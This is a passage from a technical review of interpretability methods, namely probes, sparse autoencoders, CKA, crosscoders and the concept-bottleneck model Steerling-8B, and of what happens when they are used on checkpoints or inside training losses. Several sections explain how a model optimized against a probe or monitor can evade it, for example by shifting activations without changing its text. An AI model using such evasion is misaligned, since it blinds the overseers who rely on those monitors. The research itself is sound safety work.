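A probe or an SAE describes activations under one set of weights, and further training can turn the directions it found. Suppose a property puts inputs at +2 or −2 along some direction, and every direction also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe along that direction is right 97.7% of the time. If further training turns the direction by 60 degrees, the old probe picks up only half the signal, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, and its accuracy drops to 84.1%. At 90 degrees it does no better than chance, though a newly fitted probe would still be right 97.7% of the time. CKA has no fitted parts that further training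 could make out of date.

How quickly a tool becomes outdated depends on the stage of training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracked Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, the model's middle-layer activations changed greatly, and its accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90%. A dictionary fitted at the start of that period would probably be useless by the end.

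Later changes can be much gentler. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, fitted SAEs to Gemma 2 9B and then applied them to the version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. Replacing that version's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions raised its prediction loss almost as little as using SAEs fitted to the instruction-following version itself. The reconstruction error looked somewhat worse. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the extra training mostly changed the strengths of existing features and added a few chat-specific ones with little effect on the loss. (An auditor might care most about those few.)

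For the next generation of models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained each base model's SAEs a little longer on chat responses instead of starting again. The risk that SAEs will go out of date as the model changes is therefore a strong reason to wait early in training, but a weaker one once the model has mostly stopped changing.

### The cost of refitting

Google DeepMind trained each Gemma Scope SAE on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens. The whole project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 22 million gigabytes of activations. Activations for 8 billion tokens from one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 110,000 gigabytes, or roughly 14 kilobytes per token.

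Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them. They could therefore try many SAE settings on the same stored data. But this works only if the model's weights stay fixed, because changing them makes the stored activations out of date.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Gemma Scope used about 15% of the compute it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Some studies of the Pythia models use 154 checkpoints. Using the same share of training compute at every checkpoint would take about 23 times as much compute as training the model. For the larger *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 million gigabytes of data and training more than a trillion SAE parameters.

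These figures are for collections that cover every layer of several models. Bayazit and colleagues studied one layer, with 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens, at most a tenth of the text used to train each Gemma Scope SAE. Probes take even less compute. The compute required explains why nobody refits hundreds of SAEs throughout training, but it is a poor reason to delay using probes or CKA until training ends.

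### Questions that come up later

People often don't know what to look for until a finished model does something odd. For example, nobody had an obvious reason to fit a probe for the user's first language before an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 began answering English messages in Russian. A researcher can still test a frozen model for things nobody thought of during training. Researchers outside the companies that build models often have no choice, because they receive only the final weights.

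Building structure into a model requires choosing the concepts before training. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs found no suitable list of concepts for training a large language model, so they extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used an automated annotator to label over a trillion tokens. Such a list can therefore be made, but it takes a great deal of preparation and may not include concerns that arise later.

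This reason matters less for SAEs, because a researcher can fit one without labels and interpret its latents at any time.

### Capability and measures that become targets

Developers also worry that interpretability constraints will make their models less capable. If the loss rewards something besides good predictions, training may have to trade one off against the other. In Guide Labs' tests, the drop in performance was small and didn't grow with scale. Their model with built-in concepts, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. That's encouraging, although a company competing for the top of a leaderboard might still consider 10% a lot.

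Another problem is that training on a score can make it misleading. A probe's accuracy is informative partly because training didn't push the model to raise or lower it. Once a score is part of the loss, training can improve it without changing what it was supposed to measure. For example, a network can lower a CKA penalty by adding large, irrelevant activity. In general, models optimized against a monitor can learn to evade it.

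Reading checkpoints creates no such pressure unless developers use the results to decide which training run to keep. Even then, choosing among a few runs is much weaker optimization than making millions of small corrections to the weights.

### What researchers have learned from checkpoints

Studies of checkpoints saved during training are common, and some are nearly as old as the tools. In their 2017 work on SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues took two image classifiers and compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the same network at the end. Layers near the input generally reached their final form first, although the very top layers were an exception.

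The SVCCA paper used its finding that early layers settle first to change how networks are trained. Its method, Freeze Training, stops updating each layer after a share of the training time that matches the layer's position, so the third of ten layers stops after 30%. This saved compute and improved accuracy on new images. The SVCCA measure later did badly at matching layers between image networks, so the success of Freeze Training is useful separate evidence that the early layers had settled.

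Probes can show when information becomes readable during training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gave sequences of four factual statements to training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. The first three statements were either all true or all false, and a linear probe used the model's activations to predict which. The researchers also measured how often the model completed the fourth statement correctly.

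| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The paper describes an early jump in memorized facts, followed by a slower separation of true contexts from false ones. The probe results are only weak evidence for that order, because both measures covered about half the distance to their final values between steps 1,000 and 5,000. The AUC's gradual rise is clear, but it is noisy enough that small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. It was well below chance in the untrained network, and it fell from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering.

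The timing can also depend on model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to identify a "binding", a link between items that the prompt sets up, from six possible answers. The binding became more readable during training in Pythia models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. In the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, probe accuracy showed no clear trend and ended at or below the one in six expected from guessing.

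Researchers also use probes to look for information that a model encodes but can't yet use in its output. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) fits a new probe at each checkpoint to test whether the correct answer can be read from the final layer before the model can produce it. It uses 200 examples per task and keeps a fifth of them for testing, so each accuracy figure comes from only 40 examples. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a probe that succeeds at a single early checkpoint would be weak evidence that the answer was already readable.

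### One dictionary for several checkpoints

SAEs are harder to use for comparing checkpoints. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds learn partly different dictionaries even when the model is the same. If a researcher fits a separate SAE to each checkpoint, latent 2,713 in one has no connection to latent 2,713 in the next, and a latent may seem to disappear only because the new SAE learned a different dictionary.

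A crosscoder avoids this by fitting a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once. If h_c is a token's activations at checkpoint c, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c h_c + b_enc), and ĥ_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

All checkpoints share the same strengths f, but each checkpoint has its own direction for each latent. The length of these directions isn't fixed, so a latent's direction can be long at one checkpoint and close to zero at another.

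Bayazit and colleagues fitted crosscoders to Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They estimated how much ablating each latent would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the latent's total effect:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effects| over the checkpoints)

These are some of the latents from Pythia-1B:

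| What the latent responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relied more on particular word endings early in training and more on general grammatical categories later. Such changes don't always show up in test scores. In the OLMo model, accuracy had mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. The shares show when a latent has an effect but not how large the effect is, and the descriptions are based on the strongest examples, so they may not fit weaker ones.

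Because the strengths are shared, a latent in this type of crosscoder can't respond to "-ists" at one checkpoint and to all plural nouns at a later one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also uses a shared dictionary, but determines separately at each checkpoint which latents are active for a token. A latent can then respond to different tokens during training while keeping the same index number.

### Does ordinary training produce anything valid to explain?

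Checkpoint studies can show when a property appears, but they still analyse models that nobody trained to be explainable. Madsen and colleagues consider this the basic flaw in post-hoc work. They require two things of an explanation:

- *Agreement* means that the explanation correctly predicts what an intervention will do. If an explanation credits a concept with 2 points of the model's preference for an answer, but removing the concept lowers that preference by only 1.2 points, the explanation is off by 0.8.
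- *Validity* means that the intervention puts the model into a state that its training prepared it for. Replacing a word with a blank is a poor test of the word's importance if the model has never seen a blank, because its response may only reflect confusion.

Ordinary training rewards good predictions and doesn't aim at either condition. Probes and SAEs can both fail the agreement condition, because what they find may play no part in the model's output. Madsen and colleagues accept that a post-hoc explanation may turn out to be right, but object that standard training never guarantees it. Guide Labs builds the alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

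Researchers can use ablation to test whether a tool's description of a frozen model matches what the model computes, as in the experiments on sentiment directions and on BERT's grammar. These tests don't provide a general guarantee, so researchers have to repeat them for each new claim and each new kind of input.

Validity is harder to establish because ablation and steering can produce activations that rarely occur in the model. When Madsen and colleagues apply their own standard to edits of a concept, they ask that the edits use sampled values or stay within the range observed for that concept. Researchers can do much the same with a frozen model, for example by copying a latent's strength from another real input. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the combination of activations may still be unusual.

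### Several explanations can pass the same test

Interventions can rule out wrong explanations, but several incompatible ones may survive. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

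They searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to the network so that every intervention had exactly the predicted effect, including at least one for each algorithm.

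No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four tasks didn't reduce it further.

An exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so nobody knows how far this result applies to one. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They didn't test probes, SAEs or CKA, but SAEs trained from different seeds learn different dictionaries, which looks like a related problem.

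Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict or control behaviour. That is enough for a company that wants a probe to flag cyberattacks, provided the probe works on new inputs. An auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no hidden objective has weaker grounds, because another explanation that includes one might fit the same tests. Building concepts into the model wouldn't fully solve this, since Guide Labs' guarantees cover specified questions about the output, not everything inside it.

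### Models that behave alike but are not equally readable

Applying these tools after training also means accepting whatever internal organization training produced. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much that organization varies. They trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates.

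They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' activations. One tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An AI investigator using the oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the 61 models. The rate was 10.8% for those of the 61 whose quirk came from changes to the developers' original post-training data instead of extra training at the end. It was 16.3% for a separate group of "student" models, which had learned a quirk by imitating the answers of one of the 61.

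Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain the results. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the team checked this for only one quirk. But no ranking of the training methods held for every quirk, tool and model, so developers can't use the experiment to pick a method that reliably makes models easier to interpret.

The results from Szablewski and colleagues give researchers a reason to distrust success on a single test model. Researchers often create test models by adding a quirk at the end of training, which may make it easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training. However, Szablewski and colleagues used models of only about a billion parameters and didn't test linear probes or CKA. They tried SAEs but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main comparison.

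## What happens when the same tools are used during training?

A training loss can include any score that changes smoothly with a network's weights, such as CKA or the output of a linear probe. A dictionary of concepts can also be built into the network itself. Researchers have tried all of these, partly to build better models and partly to see whether a tool still works after it has been used in training.

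### CKA as a loss

Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, used CKA to help networks whose design doesn't suit their task. One example is a fully connected network, which links every neuron in a layer to every neuron in the next and usually does badly on photographs. They paired each of these target networks with a guide network of a more suitable design, gave both the same inputs, and trained the target to minimize

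loss = task loss + Σ (1 − CKA(target layer, guide layer))

The sum runs over pairs of layers at matching depths. The guide's weights never changed. Some guides were fully trained, while others had random weights and so could transfer only their architecture, not anything learned from data.

| Target network and task | Guide | Target alone | With trained guide | With untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
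| Fully connected, 50 layers, photographs | ResNet-18 | 1.65% | 7.50% | 13.10% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide layers, photographs | ResNet-18 | 34.09% | 43.01% | 39.47% |
| ResNet-50 without its shortcut connections, photographs | ResNet-50 | 70.02% | 78.91% | 68.17% |
| Recurrent network, copying a sequence | Transformer | 14.35% | 23.27% | 42.56% |
| Transformer, checking for an even number of ones | Recurrent network | 71.98% | 78.49% | 70.38% |
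| Recurrent network, predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | Transformer | 69.19 | 40.01 | 59.61 |

For photographs, an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the network's top five guesses. Every target improved with a trained guide. An untrained ResNet-18 gets 0.24% of photographs right, yet the 50-layer network improved more with it as a guide than with the trained version. The 50-layer network's resulting score of 13.10% is still too low to be useful in practice, but the untrained guide kept it from overfitting immediately. Removing the guide after only 150 training steps had the same benefit, which suggests that the guide mainly moved the weights to a better starting point.

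The team also checked the effect without CKA. They guided one fully connected network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer. The two guided networks' mistakes overlapped about as much as the two guides' did, so each guided network seems to have picked up something specific to its guide.

CKA can therefore work as a training objective, but a low CKA loss doesn't mean the guide has helped. On text, the recurrent network matched the untrained transformer faster than it matched the trained one, but ended up predicting worse. The bias described earlier may contribute. Subramaniam and colleagues computed ordinary CKA on batches of 256 inputs, and at that size two unrelated random layers with 8,192 activations each would score about 0.97. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller. But the network being trained could still gain some similarity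 by spreading its representations of the inputs apart instead of arranging them as the guide does. Debiased CKA would remove most of that gain.

### A probe as a penalty or as a judge

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, started with a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that had no safety training. They had it reply to toxic online comments, labelled the replies with an existing text classifier, and fitted linear probes to predict those labels from the average activations at layer 20. They then used the probes to train the model in two ways.

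The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's output to the loss, hoping that the model would learn from the comments without becoming more toxic:

loss = prediction loss + λp, where p = σ(w · h + b)

The second was direct preference optimization. The original model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the probe picked the least toxic as "chosen" and the most toxic as "rejected". Training then minimized

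loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to the original. In a comparison run, the text classifier picked the replies instead.

About 22–23% of replies were toxic before training. Wehner and Fritz fitted the table's "held-out" probes to the original model but didn't use them in training. They fitted the "refitted" probes to the new model.

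| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, text classifier picks | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference training, one probe picks | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference training, ten probes pick | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, probe penalty | 35% | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

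With preference training, toxicity stayed easier to detect when probes picked the replies than when the text classifier did. Even the probes that had done the picking still had AUCs of 0.977 and 0.987. Fine-tuning with a probe penalty showed no such advantage. It lowered the AUC of the probes in the loss from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, and toxicity was only three points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Refitting the probes recovered the lost accuracy, so the information was still there, though not quite where the old probes looked for it. (Refitting didn't help after the text classifier had picked the replies.)

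The model can easily lower the penalty without changing its text. If w · h + b is 2, the probe's output is 0.88. Shifting the activations against w until the sum is −2 lowers the output to 0.12. In preference training, the probe is used only before training starts and doesn't appear in the loss, so the model learns only from the text of the replies.

Wehner and Fritz offer a different explanation, that preference training favors keeping the features that separate chosen from rejected replies. This seems doubtful, because the model in the comparison run also learned only from text and had no more exposure to a probe's scores. The gap between the two runs may come from differences in the replies the probe and the classifier picked, or from chance. Each result comes from a single run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

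The design of the probe may matter too. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, but not attention probes or probes that take the highest score over all tokens.

### Probes as rewards for correcting mistakes

Reinforcement learning needs a score for everything the model tries. For factual accuracy, a good score takes a web search, which is slow and expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes. Their method trains Gemma 3 12B in four steps:

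1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe marks the individual claims and a second estimates whether each is false.
2. For each suspect claim, the model chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes out the retraction or correction.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the result. From the copy's activations, another probe estimates whether the retraction or correction resolved the mistake.
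4. Reinforcement learning makes highly scored responses more likely.

The team fitted the probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. They multiplied the probe's score by legibility and relevance ratings, which the original Gemma produced from the text. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Using Gemini with web search instead would have cost an estimated $344,000.

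The full system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the full system's reduction doesn't depend on training against a probe.

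After training, the probes picked corrections about as successfully from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of its own work, attributes this to the use of the frozen copy. Gradients can't pass through the probe, so the trained model can raise its score only by writing different text. It could still have learned to write text that the probe wrongly scores highly, but the ratings for legibility and relevance help prevent this.

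The team looked for other signs of cheating. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't become vaguer. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The trained model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while its scores on other benchmarks changed by a point or less.

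The system caught only 56% of false claims and failed to resolve 42% of those it caught. The same Gemini set-up labelled the training data and graded the results, so a consistent Gemini error could look like success, although the team also checked samples by hand. Training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probe under further optimization.

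Three design choices look useful in these experiments: ensuring that the model can change its score only by changing its text, running the probe on a frozen copy (or scoring everything before training), and testing with fresh probes afterwards. None of the studies varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### SAE latents and preference data

A preference dataset can teach a model things its developers didn't intend, such as flattery, if people preferred flattering answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE latents to find concepts that differ between preferred and rejected answers, so that developers can decide before training which ones the model should learn.

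If training maximizes a reward r while keeping the model close to its original behaviour π₀, the best possible result is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(r / β)

If β is 0.1 and flattery adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over an equally good plain one by e², or about 7.4. Subtracting λs from the reward r cancels this factor for a suitable λ, where s is a score for flattery such as a latent's strength or a probe's output.

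To test the idea, the team rewrote the training answers for 5% of prompts to teach Llama 3.1 8B traits such as overconfidence. They then tried four remedies: subtracting the score, steering the model towards the trait during training, asking for the trait in the training prompts, and filtering out the tokens expressing it. Steering towards the trait or asking for it can help because the model then has less of the trait to learn from the data. All four remedies generally reduced the traits, though filtering was less reliable for traits spread across a whole answer.

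### Training a model so that its explanations can be checked

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in words, but their loss rewards good reconstructions rather than true statements. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested one for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing specific claims in its descriptions with false ones. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims, though Dingeto considers this an underestimate.

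Two attempts to solve the problem failed in small test models. Training the model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions erased information that probes had been able to read. Probes fitted before further training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 steps, although the information was still there. A linear adjustment restored their accuracy.

Dingeto's solution, published in July 2026, trains the model together with small linear classifiers called heads:

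loss = prediction loss + w × loss of the heads

The heads read one layer's activations and predict facts that a program can check in the text, such as whether each of 64 chosen words appeared recently. After Pythia-160M was trained with the heads, a new probe detected these words with an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without them. The model's prediction loss rose by 0.010, which is within the margin of error and corresponds to a probability about 1% lower for the correct token. With 512 words in a layer of 768 activations, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20, which corresponds to a probability about 13–18% lower.

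The first version with 512 words shows why the fresh probe was necessary. The heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", which is nearly always right for rare words, but a fresh probe could not detect any of the words. Giving "present" and "absent" equal weight in the loss fixed this.

Descriptions of the activations also became more accurate. When a description from an autoencoder trained on the new model mentioned a word from the text, it was right 44% of the time, up from 6%. That is still poor, so Dingeto recommends trusting the probe over the description. In a harder test, an adversary inserted false words into the descriptions and picked the changes that best preserved the reconstruction score. The probe separated true from false claims with an AUC of 0.952, while a probe on the ordinary model performed at chance.

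The method makes the chosen information readable, but doesn't make the model use it. Editing the relevant activations barely changed the model's behaviour. Words outside the chosen list became no easier to detect, and the benefit faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the heads stayed in the loss. The method also needs targets with known answers, which a program can supply for whether a word appeared in a text but not for whether a model means to deceive.

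### Concept bottlenecks and sparse weights

Instead of adding a tool's score to the loss, developers can build an interpretable structure into the network. Koh and others introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model first predicts a list of labelled concepts from its input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

input → concepts → answer

A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape, then choose a species from a weighted sum of the two. A user who sees that the model has the beak wrong can correct it and get a new answer. But the list of concepts may leave out something the model needs. During training, the model then tends to encode the missing information in the concepts it does have, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, it could use slightly different strengths for "red wings" to signal the bird's size. A 2024 version for models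 that generate data added a second set of concepts, without labels, to hold whatever the list leaves out.

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, don't need a list of concepts. Training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This simplifies the model's connections, whereas an SAE limits the number of active latents and leaves the connections unchanged. OpenAI could isolate small circuits for simple tasks and trace them from neuron to neuron. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and OpenAI had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

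### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied the bottleneck idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output step, a concept layer splits the activations h into three parts:

h = (k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …) + (u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …) + remainder

Each K is the direction of one of 33,732 labelled concepts, and k is its strength, between 0 and 1. Each U is the direction of an unlabelled concept, and there are about three times as many of these. For any token, the finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts.

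The output step scores each possible token by taking the dot product of h with that token's weights, so the score splits into the same parts as h. If a "tennis" concept has a strength of 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 2.5 with the weights for "racket", it adds 2 points to that word's score. Setting the concept's strength to zero in the sum, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score by exactly 2 points.

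This looks much like an SAE with its error added back, and one could write the same exact split for a frozen model with an SAE at its last layer. The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. Steerling differs because its concepts had labels from the start and the rest of the model learned alongside them. Besides the prediction loss, training used three others:

- The *concept loss* compares the strengths with labels for short passages. A label doesn't identify the token that expresses the concept, so the loss uses the probability that at least one token does. With strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 on two tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.
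- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unlabelled concepts to represent what the labelled ones miss.
- The *independence loss* discourages the two groups from holding the same information. It is essentially the linear HSIC from the numerator of CKA, here pushed towards zero.

Training also dropped the remainder at random so that the model would rely on it less. Early in training, the correct labels often replaced the model's own concept predictions, which leaves less opportunity for leakage.

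Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. Two of them, agreement and validity, came up in their criticism of post-hoc methods.

| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | The concept layer feeds the output step |
| Agreement | An explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention | Contributions to a token's score add up exactly |
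| Validity | Training prepared the model for the intervention | The model trains with masked tokens and, later, with added concept directions |
| Interpretation | A label correctly describes what its concept encodes | Labelled text and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The concepts explain a set share of the output, and the rest is reported | The reconstruction loss and the dropped remainder |

Validity was initially a problem for Steerling. When Guide Labs steered a version from late in the first stage of training, the text became much less fluent, and some less common concepts never activated at any steering strength. The model had not been trained with added concept directions. The company then included short phases of steering in a second stage of training. The combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about the same as prompting had achieved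 with the earlier version.

### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. With the same list of concepts, it would be less than 1% of a much larger model. Its effect on ability is harder to measure. Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute:

| Model | Average over seven benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
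| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 |

The six models average 57.8. Steerling scores about 11% below that average, close to the company's figure of roughly 10%, and 23% below the best of the six, OLMo 2. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a different set of benchmarks, about 26% below the average of the five models in that comparison.

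The concept layer isn't necessarily the cause, since Steerling was also trained with less compute and on little mathematics or code in its first stage. A fair test needs two models that differ only in the concept layer. Guide Labs made such comparisons and reported a small, steady drop in performance, but only with smaller models. Comparing Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter model that lacks the layer but is otherwise identical would be more convincing.

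### What Steerling leaves unexplained

Exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a label is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to each word would still be calculated correctly, but a reader would misunderstand what had contributed. Outside researchers could check for this by fitting an ordinary probe for gender to the strengths of the sports concepts.

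The automated labels used in training are also imperfect. A language model rated their relevance to new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average. In a small study covering 34 concepts, people rated the automated names higher than names written by other people (3.98 versus 3.50). But they judged the names against lists of typical words, which doesn't test what the concepts encode inside Steerling. The list may also lack concepts that safety researchers need, since only about eight of its 33,732 labels were written specifically for alignment.

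Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's output scores. It calculates this as

(|labelled part| + |unlabelled part|) / (|labelled part| + |unlabelled part| + |remainder|)

This measure counts concepts that nobody has named. If the labelled part of a score were 2, the unlabelled part 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 89%, though labelled concepts would account for only 22%. Removing the remainder raises the measure to 100% by definition, but when the company tried this in a smaller model, the model lost too much ability.

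The concept layer also comes after all the transformer's other layers, so it can show that "tennis" raised the score for "racket", but not how the earlier layers computed "tennis".

Guide Labs created the list of concepts, chose the measures of interpretability and ran the tests on its own model, often with language models as judges. In a more independent test, outsiders would hide a quirk in Steerling, as Szablewski and colleagues did with other models, and see whether the concept layer helps auditors find it.
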